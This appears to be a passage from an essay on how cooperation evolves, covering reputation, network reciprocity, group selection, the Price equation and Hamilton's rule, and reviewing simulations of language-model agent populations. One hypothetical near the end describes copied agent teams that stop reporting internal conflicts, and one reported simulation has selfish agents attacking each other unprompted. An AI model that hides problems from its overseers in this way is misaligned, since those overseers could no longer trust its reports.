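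The calculation assumes that helpers do not damage their reputations when they refuse a non-helper, so a community needs a rule for judging refusals. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) describes simulations in which one such rule emerged. Under this "stern-judging" rule, agents gain a good reputation by helping those in good standing or refusing those in bad standing, and a bad one by doing the reverse. The model included competition between groups, so it does not show that the rule would emerge without such competition.

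AI agents could easily exceed a threshold of one-third. A trading platform can log every deal and show the log to all its users, so that *q* is close to 1 for anything the log covers. Such a log could also make up for poor memory. Righi and Takács (2018) found in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* that direct reciprocity beats reputation-based strategies when its memory is unlimited, but that reputation-based strategies can dominate when that memory is flawed.

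The records have to be accurate, though. When Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues let players meet only once and watch each other's dealings, the Bayesian Reciprocator still did well when players made mistakes in more than 20 per cent of their actions. But once observers misperceived 7.5 per cent of what they saw, selfish players won. Mistaken observations do more damage because they lead observers to disagree about who deserves help. Fake reviews could have the same effect in a market of AI agents, and a sales log might not show whether an agent warned its partners about a bad seller.

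If accounts are cheap, a non-helper can open a new one after every refusal. It then never has a known reputation, so its *q* is effectively zero even if the platform keeps perfect records. It earns 3 units per meeting while honest agents earn 2. A charge of more than 1 unit for each new account would remove the advantage. The platform could instead let its users refuse all newcomers, but honest newcomers would then struggle to get started. Tying accounts to verified owners avoids much of this problem, as long as owners cannot easily get others to open accounts for them.

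### Fixed neighbours

Helping can sometimes spread without memory or reputation if agents interact only with a few neighbours. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) derives the condition *b*/*c* > *k*, where *k* is the average number of neighbours. A helper loses *c* for each neighbour, and each neighbour gains *b*. If *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, agents must have fewer than three neighbours on average for helping to spread.

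A ring in which every agent has two neighbours shows how this works. Suppose that a long row of helpers borders on a long row of non-helpers. The last helper receives help from one side and pays for two neighbours, so it earns 1. The non-helper next to it receives help from one side and pays nothing, so it earns 3. But these two never compete for the same place. In the model, an agent chosen at random dies and its neighbours compete to fill the gap:

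- If the last helper dies, the helper behind it, which earns 4, competes with the non-helper, which earns 3.
- If that non-helper dies, the last helper, which earns 1, competes with a non-helper further along, which earns 0.

Helpers have the better chance in both cases, so their row tends to grow. If *b* were below 2, non-helpers would have the better chance in both.

The model also assumes a large population in which payoffs only slightly affect who fills a gap. *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* (Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi, 2019) reports that experiments with people seem to confirm the rule, but not the assumption behind it that people imitate their more successful neighbours.

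AI agents are unlikely to meet this condition often. An agent in an online market can deal with thousands of others, and if it has a thousand neighbours, each act of help would have to bring a benefit more than a thousand times as large as the helper's loss. Copying would also have to be local, so that a helper's copies end up next to it. An owner who copies the best agent in the whole market and places the copies anywhere breaks up the clusters that helpers depend on.

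### Agents that can read each other's code

Unlike animals, programs could inspect each other's source code before acting, which would let them cooperate in a single encounter without any record of past behavior. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004 as "program equilibrium".

In the simplest version, each owner submits a program that helps if the other program's code is identical to its own and refuses otherwise. Two such programs both help, and each owner earns 2. An owner who switches to a program that never helps gets 0, because the code no longer matches and the other program refuses. Neither owner can gain by switching alone.

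Exact matching is fragile, since an extra space in the code prevents cooperation. A program could instead simulate its partner and copy the result, but two programs that simulate each other might never finish. One solution is for each program to skip the simulation and cooperate in a small, random share of cases, so that the chain of simulations eventually stops.

Present AI agents don't fit this scheme well. Reading a model's weights doesn't reveal what an agent will do the way reading a short program does. Companies also keep the weights of many models secret. Even an agent that published its prompt and model would have to prove that it was actually running them. A trusted platform that ran both agents could confirm this, but it would still have to predict their behaviour.

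### Help that nobody repays

None of these mechanisms rewards anonymous help between strangers who will not meet again. For example, an agent might discover that a stranger's password has leaked and send an unsigned warning. Sending it lowers the agent's payoff by 1 unit and brings no return, because *w* and *q* are both zero and neither side can read the other's code.

Large public goods are hard to sustain even when agents meet often and know each other's records. Suppose that 100 agents maintain a shared list of unreliable sellers, and that each contribution uses 1 unit of the contributor's resources and produces 3 units of benefit, spread equally among all of them. A contributor gets back 0.03 units, for a net loss of 0.97. It can stop contributing when others free ride, but this also harms everyone who did contribute. Punishing only the free riders would be fairer, but punishing also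 uses resources, and agents may leave it to others. Nowak therefore treats punishment as a support for other mechanisms, not as a separate mechanism. In the simulations in *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* (Zhang and Perc, 2016), agents that adjusted their contributions to those of others did sustain public goods, but their groups were also in conflict with one another.

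Direct reciprocity doesn't reward help to those who can never return it. A trading agent may deal with the same farm every week for years, but the farm's animals can never return its help. Reputation can reward the agent for treating them well only if its other partners care how it treats animals and can find out. If those partners look only at prices and delivery times, an agent that pays extra for better treatment of the animals will do worse than one that doesn't.

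## Experiments on selection in populations of language models

The programs in Axelrod's tournaments followed fixed rules, so their success depended only on the payoffs and the other programs. Language models that play the same games have already been trained on a huge amount of human writing about fairness, revenge and the prisoner's dilemma itself. Since late 2024, researchers have put such models into simulated populations, copied the agents that did well and observed whether helping became more common.

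When cooperation does increase, selection is only one possible cause. The model may have learned to cooperate in training and might do so whatever the game rewarded. Copying may also be biased. Rewriting may have made the prompts in Pilgrim and colleagues' market more careful, and it could similarly make strategies more cooperative without any selection. Some experiments can rule out these explanations much better than others.

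### Advice passed down ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 12 agents each started with 10 units of a resource and were paired at random for 12 rounds. One agent in each pair could give away any amount of its resource, and its partner received double that amount. After the game, the six richest agents survived and six new agents replaced the rest. The new agents' prompts contained the survivors' strategies and scores, with an instruction to modify this advice into a strategy of their own. Each run lasted ten generations and used the same model for all agents, and each model had five runs.

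No agent met the same partner twice, so direct reciprocity was impossible. But donors saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. Recipients gained twice what donors gave up, so under the rule *q* > *c*/*b*, reputation can sustain giving if donors know the record of more than half their partners. After the first round, these donors had some information about every partner.

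Even so, the results depended on the model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation rose sharply in three runs out of five. With GPT-4o, average wealth fell over the generations in all five. Some runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash improved for a while and then declined sharply. A randomly chosen Claude strategy from the first generation opened with a gift of 40 per cent, and one from the tenth opened with 62 per cent. For GPT-4o, the figures were 20 and 6 per cent.

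Claude's three successful runs began with average gifts of 50, 53 and 54 per cent, and its two failed runs with 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population that starts below some threshold ends up giving nothing. A threshold would fit the theory, in which tit-for-tat players do better than non-helpers only once they are common enough, but five runs are too few to establish one.

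Biased copying is a serious possibility, as Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge. New agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read in the Claude run they examined, but often less generous in the GPT-4o run. Rewriting could therefore have pushed the two populations in opposite directions even if a random half of the agents had survived. In the Claude run, the more generous agents survived in six generations, which is not far from what chance would produce.

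In a further test, donors could see only the recipient's last gift. Claude's improvement was smaller, which suggests that reputation contributed to it. In another, a gift was worth 1.5 or three times what the donor gave up, instead of twice, but cooperation still rose with Claude and fell with GPT-4o. If the payoffs were driving the results, one might expect a change that large to have had more effect.

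The agents also responded very differently to an option to punish, which let them spend some of their resources to destroy twice as much of a partner's. With this option, Claude populations became richer on average. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters, compared with 0.06 per cent for Claude, and made themselves much poorer.

Choosing survivors at random, as Pilgrim and colleagues did in their neutral condition, would show how much of the change came from rewriting. As another check, Vallinder and Hughes suggest comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population. Neither would rule out that agents planned for selection, since the prompt told them that the best-performing half would survive.

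### Copying without rewriting

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, avoided biased copying by fixing the strategies in advance. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turned these into code. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three styles of prompt. Each simulated agent inherited only one of these three attitudes, and drew a strategy at random from the 25 with that attitude before each match.

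The populations then went through a Moran process, a standard model of selection in small populations that Patrick Moran introduced in 1958. In this version it works as follows:

1. Each of 12 agents plays 1,000 rounds against every other agent, and its total payoff is its fitness.
2. The program picks one agent to copy, with a probability proportional to its fitness.
3. It removes an agent at random, regardless of fitness, and puts the copy in its place.
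4. It repeats these steps until all the agents have the same attitude.

If attitudes made no difference to payoffs, each attitude's chance of taking over in a Moran process would equal its starting share. An attitude that starts with four of 12 agents, for example, would take over in about a third of the runs. A large departure from this neutral baseline over many runs is evidence of selection.

In the game used by Willis and colleagues, two agents that cooperate get 3 points each per round, and two that refuse get 1 each. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. With ChatGPT-4o's basic prompt, aggressive agents averaged 1.81 points against each other, 2.09 against cooperative agents and 2.26 against neutral ones. Cooperative agents averaged only 1.55 against aggressive agents but about 3 against cooperative or neutral ones.

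With four agents of each attitude, the aggressive ones therefore average about 2.08 points a round and the others about 2.47. The next copy has a 29.6 per cent chance of being aggressive, while the agent it replaces has a 33.3 per cent chance. This small difference builds up over many steps. Aggression took over in 14 of 100 runs instead of the expected 33.

When eight of the 12 agents start out aggressive, the same payoffs give all three attitudes an average of about 1.94, so selection initially favours none of them. Aggression won 66 per cent of these runs, almost exactly its starting share. Cooperative agents do well only when they meet enough other cooperators.

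This design rules out biased copying, because the strategies never change. But training could still affect which strategies the models wrote. With the basic prompt, neutral strategies cooperated with each other about as reliably as cooperative ones did, and Willis and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning to match human values may be responsible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about scientists sharing their findings, so the team changed the scenario to commercial engineering.

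The models also seem to have been better at writing cooperative strategies than aggressive ones. Their aggressive strategies did poorly against 11 standard programs written by people, too. When the team asked ChatGPT-4o to criticise and rewrite its strategies, the aggressive ones rose from 2.09 to 2.57 points a round against cooperative ones. Selection did act against aggression in these populations, but its strength depended partly on how well the models could write aggressive strategies.

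The game also made cooperation easier to sustain. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat can keep out agents that never cooperate if pairs meet more than twice on average, and here they met 1,000 times. No new type could enter the population once a run had started, so García and van Veelen's argument that cooperation eventually gives way to new variants could not apply.

### Newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and raised the number of runs per condition from 100 to 500. The table gives the percentage of runs in which aggression took over, as a range across models and prompt styles. "Errors" means that 10 per cent of moves were reversed at random.

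| | Expected without selection | Models from 2025 study | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal start, no errors** | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% |
| **Equal start, errors** | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% |
| **Aggressive majority, no errors** | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% |
| **Aggressive majority, errors** | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% |

Zúñiga Bolívar had stated four hypotheses in advance:

- **The cooperative bias persists.** This held. From an equal start without errors, the cooperative attitude won more often than either of the others in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. The neutral attitude narrowly led in the other two.
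- **Aggressive strategies catch up as models improve.** This held only in part. With the basic prompt, aggressive agents earned between 45 and 81 per cent as much as cooperative ones. Asking models to criticise and rewrite their strategies narrowed the gap in all four cases, to 92.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- **Models from different companies differ.** Zúñiga Bolívar counts this as confirmed. With the basic prompt and an equal start, aggression won 14 per cent of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 2 per cent with each of the others.
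- **Newer models cope better with errors.** The evidence leaned this way but was too weak to confirm it. Errors reduced cooperative wins by about 6 percentage points on average for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The result on companies needs some care, because one of the three models that differed significantly from Gemini 3.1 Pro was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is also made by Google. Each company's model also turned its own strategies into code, so differences in coding ability could have affected the results. Zúñiga Bolívar therefore treats the company as a predictor of the outcome, not as an established cause.

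Each model wrote only one set of 75 strategies per prompt style, and all 500 runs drew on that set. The extra runs show more precisely how those strategies compete, but not whether the model would write similar ones if asked again.

Errors had a clearer effect. They made aggression win more often from an equal start in all 12 combinations, and in a few it won more often than it would have without selection. Willis and colleagues had suggested why: when moves can go wrong by accident, an agent cannot be sure a refusal was deliberate, so mild aggression may go unpunished.

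### Moral types that reproduce

In these experiments, agents could only cooperate or refuse. *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a wider range of actions. In its text-based environment, SOCIAL-EVOL, hunter-gatherers collect plants, hunt, share food, talk, rob, fight and have children. The agents, called MORE, keep memories of one another, make plans and check whether their actions fit their assigned morality.

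The prompt gives each agent one of four moral types. Universal agents help everyone, reciprocal agents help those who treat them well, kin-focused agents help their families, and selfish agents help nobody. Children inherit their parents' type exactly. Each run started with two agents of each type, all using GPT-5-mini. Zhou and colleagues recorded which types still had living members after 80 steps.

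| | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| **Scarce food** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Less time to talk** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Moral types hidden** | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Selfish agents survived in only four of the 20 runs, while universal agents survived in 12. Zhou and colleagues conclude that selection favours cooperation. They also describe "self-purging", in which selfish agents saw others of their own type as rivals when food was scarce and attacked them first. When moral types were hidden, universal agents did best because they never had to work out whom to trust, whereas reciprocal agents sometimes misjudged potential partners.

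The results give weaker support to the most generous types than this conclusion suggests. Kin-focused agents did best in the baseline setting, and still did when the team switched to Qwen-3.5 or Kimi-K2.5. The other settings had only four runs each, so a single run changes a survival rate by 25 percentage points. With only two founders per type, some types will also die out through bad luck. Running the simulation with four sets of identical agents would show how often this happens, but Zhou and colleagues report no such control.

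A bigger problem is that, under the experiment's definition, selfish agents have children but do not look after them. Newborns start with so little health that they usually need food from a parent, so a selfish line could die out even if cooperation between adults brought no advantage. To test cooperation separately, the experiment would need agents that feed their children but cheat everyone else, which is close to what the successful kin-focused agents did.

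Because children inherit their type unchanged, biased copying cannot explain the results, but the model's training may still have affected them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that individual agents follow their prompts, and treat only the rise and fall of the types as a finding. But selfish agents attacked one another even though the prompt did not tell them to. They may have reasoned that attacking would help them survive, or they may have behaved like selfish characters in the stories GPT-5-mini was trained on. The second explanation is worth testing because an agent that fights loses health and gains none directly.

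### Changing the game but not the strategies

Familiar games make it especially hard to separate the effects of training from those of selection. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, warn that when models can see how their actions lead to rewards, they may recall cooperative behaviour from training. Disguising the game may not prevent this. When Willis and colleagues described the prisoner's dilemma as a trade negotiation or another everyday situation, the models still seemed to recognise it and wrote strategies taken from game theory.

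Gupta and colleagues instead built a shared-resource game in which agents have to discover the payoffs from experience, which makes memorised answers less useful. But the language-model agents read about how others have done and decide for themselves what to change, rather than copying successful strategies directly, so the design cannot separate selection from the model's own judgement.

A better way to isolate selection is to keep the same strategies and change the conditions under which they compete. If the outcome changes, training alone cannot explain the difference. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* by varying the size of the groups agents played in.

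The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write 512 "collective" and 512 "selfish" strategies each for three games. In the public goods game, the program doubles all contributions and divides them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, agents harvest a resource that grows back unless they take too much. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and agents saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not which ones.

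The simulated population consisted of 512 users, each with an assistant based on one of the models and one of the two attitudes. After a few games in randomly formed groups, every user compared results with another user chosen at random and adopted that user's model and attitude with probability

1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*π*<sub>other</sub> − *π*<sub>own</sub>)</sup>),

where *π* is a user's total payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. Users with equal payoffs copy each other half the time. If the other user is ahead by 0.1, the probability rises only to 52.5 per cent, and even the largest possible lead raises it only to 73 per cent. This is a weak preference for success, but it operated over 2,000 generations. Users also switched model or attitude at random now and then, so without selection about half of them would have been collective in the long run. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations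 of 100 runs. Welfare is 0 per cent at the worst possible total payoff and 100 per cent at the best.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collective users, groups of 4** | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| **Collective users, groups of 64** | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| **Welfare, groups of 4** | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| **Welfare, groups of 64** | 4% | 23% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selection favoured selfish users in every game and left the population much poorer. The models and strategies were the same in both group sizes, so training cannot explain the difference. Biased rewriting cannot explain it either, because a user who changed attitude drew a ready-made strategy at random. Any cooperative tendencies the models had acquired in training did not prevent this outcome.

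Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that the different selection rules or population sizes might explain why this result differs from the Moran experiments. The loss of targeted retaliation seems at least as likely an explanation, because two agents that play repeatedly can retaliate against each other, but no agent in an anonymous group of 64 can single out a free rider.

Selection also favoured some models over others. In groups of four, 84 per cent of users in the common pool game ended up with Gemini, about half of them with the selfish attitude. Welfare remained high because Gemini's selfish strategies managed the resource well in small groups. In groups of 64, the selfish version of GPT-5.4 Mini made up 65 per cent of the population in the public goods game and 80 per cent in the collective risk game. A developer who tested these models only in small groups could therefore misjudge how they would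 behave in large ones.

The simulation leaves out reputation, communication and brand loyalty, and Willis and colleagues present it as a warning, not a forecast. The results depended on how strongly users preferred success, although larger groups remained more dangerous.

They attribute the better results in groups of four partly to group selection. Small groups are more likely to consist entirely of collective agents by chance, and if those groups earn much more than others, users will copy their members. But contributors also lose less in small groups. In the public goods game, a contributor gives up 1 unit and gets back 2 divided by the group size, for a net loss of 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. An experiment that kept this loss constant while varying group size could show how much of the difference in results comes from competition between groups.

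## Group selection and when it is needed

Measuring how much competition between groups helped the collective agents in Willis and colleagues' groups of four requires counting success between groups separately from success within them. Biologists have an equation for this, which also shows how altruism can spread even though every altruist does worse than its neighbours.

Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, defined group selection as genetic change caused by some populations dying out or multiplying more than others. AI agents inherit weights, prompts and code instead of genes, and their groups might be teams or whole companies. A group succeeds if it grows, splits into more groups or attracts imitators.

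### Two groups of ten

Suppose there are two groups of ten agents, one with eight altruists and the other with two. Every agent starts with a fitness of 10, meaning that it would leave ten copies in the next generation. An altruist gives up 1 unit of fitness to produce 5 units, which its whole group shares equally. Each member, including the altruist, gains half a unit, so the altruist ends up half a unit worse off than if it had done nothing.

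| | Group with 8 altruists | Group with 2 altruists | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruists at the start** | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| **Copies per altruist** | 13 | 10 | 12.4 |
| **Copies per non-altruist** | 14 | 11 | 11.6 |
| **Total copies** | 132 | 108 | 240 |
| **Altruists among the copies** | 104 (78.8%) | 20 (18.5%) | 124 (51.7%) |

In each of the two groups, an altruist leaves one fewer copy than a non-altruist, so the altruists' share of the group falls. Yet their share of the whole population rises, because most of them belong to the group that grows faster. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

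### The Price equation

George Price, a former chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published an equation in 1970 that can separate the two effects. For a population of groups, it reads

*w̄* Δ*p̄* = Cov(*w<sub>j</sub>*, *p<sub>j</sub>*) + E(*w<sub>j</sub>* Δ*p<sub>j</sub>*).

The symbols have these meanings:

- *p<sub>j</sub>* is the share of altruists in group *j* at the start, and Δ*p<sub>j</sub>* is the change in that share within one generation.
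- *p̄* is the share of altruists in the whole population, and Δ*p̄* is its change.
- *w<sub>j</sub>* is the average fitness of the members of group *j*, and *w̄* is the average fitness in the whole population.
- Cov is the covariance across groups. It is positive if groups with more altruists than average also tend to have higher fitness than average.
- E is the average across groups, with larger groups counting for more.

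The covariance measures selection between groups, and the average measures selection within them. *The Price Equation Program* (Frank, 2018) gives the same equation with fitness divided by the population average, so *w̄* drops out.

In the example, average fitness is 13.2 in the more altruistic group, 10.8 in the other and 12 overall. The more altruistic group's fitness is 1.2 above average, and its share of altruists is 0.3 above average. The other group is below average by the same amounts, so the covariance is 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. Within the groups, the altruists' share falls by 0.0121 and 0.0148 respectively. Multiplying each change by the group's fitness gives −0.16 for both groups, so the average is also −0.16. Adding this to the covariance gives 0.20, and dividing by the overall fitness of 12 gives a rise of 0.0167 in the altruists' overall share, from 50 to 51.7 per cent.

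If each group instead has five altruists, both groups have an average fitness of 12 and the covariance is zero. Altruists leave 11.5 copies each and non-altruists 12.5, so selection inside the groups contributes −0.25, and the altruists' share falls to 47.9 per cent. The altruists lose because the groups are now alike, since the costs, the benefits and the total number of altruists have not changed.

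Dividing agents into groups at random does not create enough variation between groups either. By chance, some groups of ten will have seven altruists and others three. If half of a large population is altruistic, the between-group term averages +0.10 and the within-group term −0.225, so the altruists' share falls to about 49 per cent. In random groups, altruists receive no more help from others than non-altruists do. Their only extra income is the half unit they get back from their own gift, which does not cover the cost of 1. Random grouping may therefore have done less for the collective agents in groups of four than Willis and colleagues suggest, although this calculation leaves out those agents' ability to react to earlier rounds.

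### Why closed groups lose their altruists

The altruists' success in the original example would not last if the groups kept growing at these rates and nobody moved between them. The altruists' overall share would rise for eight generations, to about 59 per cent, while the more altruistic group became five times as large as the other. But free riders would be gaining share inside that group the whole time, and once it made up most of the population, their gains would lower the altruists' overall share. By the eighteenth generation, that share would be below the original 50 per cent, and it would keep falling towards zero.

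For altruists to last, something has to keep renewing the differences between groups. Members might regularly leave and form new groups with others like themselves. Alternatively, groups that happen to consist entirely of altruists might found new groups faster than free riders can enter the old ones.

Help that severely harms the helper can evolve only when the mix of types differs greatly from group to group. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* (2025) used a model and experiments to study cooperators that destroy themselves in helping others. In that study, cooperators gained more between groups than they lost within them only when groups averaged fewer than about 1.5 individuals, a size at which groups usually contain just one type.

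### How many groups it takes

The two-group example starts with many altruists. In *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, Traulsen and Nowak (2006) asked whether altruism could spread from a single mutant. In their model, agents reproduce one at a time, as in a Moran process, and offspring join their parent's group. When a group outgrows its maximum size of *n*, it usually loses a random member, but occasionally it splits in two and another random group disappears to make room. An altruist gives up *c* of its own payoff to provide a benefit *b*, which the other members of its group share.

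Groups with more altruists grow faster and so split more often. If payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, splits are rare and nobody migrates, selection favours the altruist in a population of *m* groups when

*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*.

This simple form assumes many large groups. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, rederived the exact result, which without migration is

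*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/(*m* − 2).

The −2 comes from multiplying two chances. The mutant's descendants must first take over their own group and then spread to all the others. If *s* is a small number that measures how strongly payoffs affect reproduction, the chances are approximately:

- taking over the group: (1/*n*) × [1 − *s*((*n* − 1)*c* + *b*)/2]
- spreading to all the other groups: (1/*m*) × [1 + *s*(*m* − 1)(*b* − *c*)/2]

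Within a group, the altruist is at a disadvantage because the benefit it provides goes to its rivals. Between groups, a purely altruistic group has an advantage of *b* − *c* over a purely selfish one. A mutant with no effect on payoffs would take over the population with probability 1/(*nm*). The altruist is more likely than this to take over if (*m* − 1)(*b* − *c*) exceeds (*n* − 1)*c* + *b*, which rearranges to the exact condition.

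For groups of ten, the ratio of benefit to cost must exceed the following values:

| Number of groups | Simple formula | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| **20** | 1.50 | 1.56 |
| **10** | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| **5** | 3.00 | 4.33 |
| **3** | 4.33 | 11.00 |
| **2** | 6.00 | no ratio is enough |

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a population needs at least eight groups of ten for selection to favor altruism. As the number of groups falls, the benefit-to-cost ratio this requires rises slowly at first and then very steeply. With two groups, altruism does worse than a neutral mutation however large its benefit, because one takeover between groups cannot make up for the altruists' disadvantage within their own.

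Migration raises the threshold further. When there are many groups, it adds *μ*/*q* to the right-hand side of the condition, where *μ* is the chance that a new offspring moves to another group and *q* is the chance that a full group splits. Altruism must then provide one extra unit of benefit per unit of cost if *μ* equals *q*, and ten extra units if *μ* is ten times *q*.

### The dispute among biologists

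In the first half of the twentieth century, biologists often explained behaviour as being for the good of the species without asking how it could spread. The zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards made the argument explicit in 1962. He claimed that groups whose members limited their own breeding would outlast groups that outgrew their food supply, and that such restraint was widespread in nature. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* points out that this argument ignores selection inside the group, where animals that breed freely leave more young than those that hold back.

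Two critics of group selection were especially influential. In 1964, John Maynard Smith modeled mice living in separate haystacks. He assumed that selfish mice would completely replace altruists in any mixed haystack before the mice next dispersed, so altruism could survive only in haystacks with no selfish founders. George Williams, in his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, argued that biologists should not appeal to the good of the group when selection on individuals explains a trait. For example, a herd of deer may be fast only because each deer is better off running fast. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, in *On The False Allure of Group Selection*, considers clearing away these misconceptions about group selection the most important advance in evolutionary biology since Darwin.

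Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson led a revival of group selection, notably with their 1998 book *Unto Others*. They agreed that selection within groups works against altruists but argued that critics had been too quick to assume that it always outweighs selection between groups. In Maynard Smith's haystack model, for example, free riders had time to take over mixed haystacks completely before the mice dispersed. If the mice disperse earlier, mixed haystacks still contain altruists, and those with more altruists can send out more mice. Wilson and Wilson, in *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology*, called on the field to revisit its 1960s rejection of group selection.

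Some researchers objected to the revival of group selection. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner replied that 45 years of research had shown methods based on kinship to be easier to apply to particular species than those based on group selection. In *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012), the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the idea makes less sense the more carefully one thinks about it.

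Part of the quarrel arose because people used "group selection" to mean two different things. In *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, Gardner (2015) notes that theorists now widely accept that some groups can do better than others because of their members' traits. This is much weaker than saying that groups are adapted to succeed, as a body is. Gardner shows that groups will look designed for their own success only if there is almost no selection within them, for example because their members are identical or are prevented from competing. Otherwise, selection may favour traits that make the group less successful.

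### Wade's beetles

Experiments showed that selection between groups can work when someone enforces it. In the 1970s, the biologist Michael Wade kept many small populations of flour beetles. Every 37 days, he selected populations with large numbers of adults in one treatment and populations with small numbers in another. Charles Goodnight, a former student of Wade's, later reviewed the laboratory experiments on group selection and concluded that it had worked in every one, according to ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*.

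The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the beetles. In his account, when beetles were selected for small populations, the adults ate more eggs and larvae instead of showing the restraint in breeding that Wynne-Edwards had imagined. Both behaviours keep numbers down, so selecting for small populations could favour either. Yudkowsky thinks Wynne-Edwards and his allies predicted restraint because they found it attractive, and never looked for uglier ways to get the same result.

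This shows that the result of group selection depends on what exactly makes a group successful. It does not show that group selection is weak, since the populations did respond to it. Suppose an owner copies only the teams of agents that report the fewest internal conflicts. Teams that settle their disputes would spread, but so would teams that stop reporting them.

### Hamilton's rule

William Hamilton approached altruism through relatives. In papers from 1963 and 1964, he argued that selection favours an altruistic act when

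*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the altruist's loss, *b* is the recipient's gain and *r* is their relatedness. An animal shares about half its genes with a full sibling through recent descent, so *r* is one-half, and a gene for helping siblings can spread if they gain more than twice what the helper loses. The helper may leave fewer offspring, but the siblings it helps are likely to carry the same gene. Maynard Smith called this kin selection.

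Family ties can make *r* positive, but so can anything else that directs help to carriers of the altruistic trait more often than chance would. In the original two groups, an altruist's help goes to an altruist, sometimes itself, 68 per cent of the time. A random member of a non-altruist's group is an altruist only 32 per cent of the time. The difference, 0.36, is *r*. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, *rb* is 1.8, which exceeds the cost, so altruists increase. When both groups have five altruists, *r* is zero and altruists decline.

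Frank (2013) points out that theorists have extended the idea well beyond similarity through recent common ancestors but have kept the old name, which causes much confusion. Relatedness can even be negative, if the recipient is less likely than a random member of the population to carry the trait. Selection can then favour spite, where an agent accepts a loss to harm another.

### One process or two

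Hamilton's rule and the Price equation give the same answer for the two groups. Under Hamilton's rule, the net advantage is *rb* − *c* = 0.8, and multiplying it by 0.25, the variance of the trait when half the population has it, gives 0.20. In the Price equation, selection between groups contributes 0.36 and selection inside them contributes −0.16, which also add up to 0.20. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) shows that the results match because both methods start from the same association between trait and fitness and divide it differently. Kin selection separates an agent's effect on itself from the effect of its partners, while group selection separates differences between groups from differences inside them. Gardner concludes that the long dispute over which one explains altruism was "largely over nothing".

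Traulsen and Nowak presented their model as evidence that group selection is a separate process, and doubted that kin selection could reproduce it. Lehmann and colleagues later derived the same condition from kin selection. Splits and migration are so rare in the model that, by the time one happens, every group descends from one agent. Relatedness within a group is therefore 1 whenever groups compete.

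In a second model, where groups split every generation, Lehmann and colleagues found that relatedness falls as the number of groups falls. Without migration, it is about 0.91 with 100 groups of ten and 0.82 with 50 groups of the same size. With fewer groups, an agent is as similar to its fellow members as before, but agents in other groups are more likely to carry the same trait, so helping one's own group favours the trait less.

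Some theorists still reject the equivalence. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues argued in 2012 that the Price equation is true but empty, because it only rearranges numbers that someone has already observed or assumed. Gardner accepts that the equation makes no predictions without further assumptions, but thinks it is useful as a definition of selection.

To see why this objection matters, suppose instead that the altruists in the example produce their 5 units each only if their group has at least eight of them. In groups with eight and two altruists, the statistical method behind Hamilton's rule then gives a benefit of about 6.7, and the rule correctly implies that altruists increase. If the groups had seven and three, the benefit would be zero and altruists would decline. Both calculations are correct, but the value of *b* in one generation is a poor guide to the next. Predicting what will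 happen requires a model of how help works in that population.

The dispute is also about which method is more useful. In Wilson's *Master Class*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch explains that both sides accept that the methods are equivalent where both apply, but Gardner considers kin selection mathematically richer. One of Gardner's reasons is that group members may have very different roles. Averaging the number of copies left by a queen bee and by her workers does not give a meaningful measure of the colony's success. A group of AI agents could raise the same difficulty if its owner copied only the agent that directs the others.

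### When repetition and group competition combine

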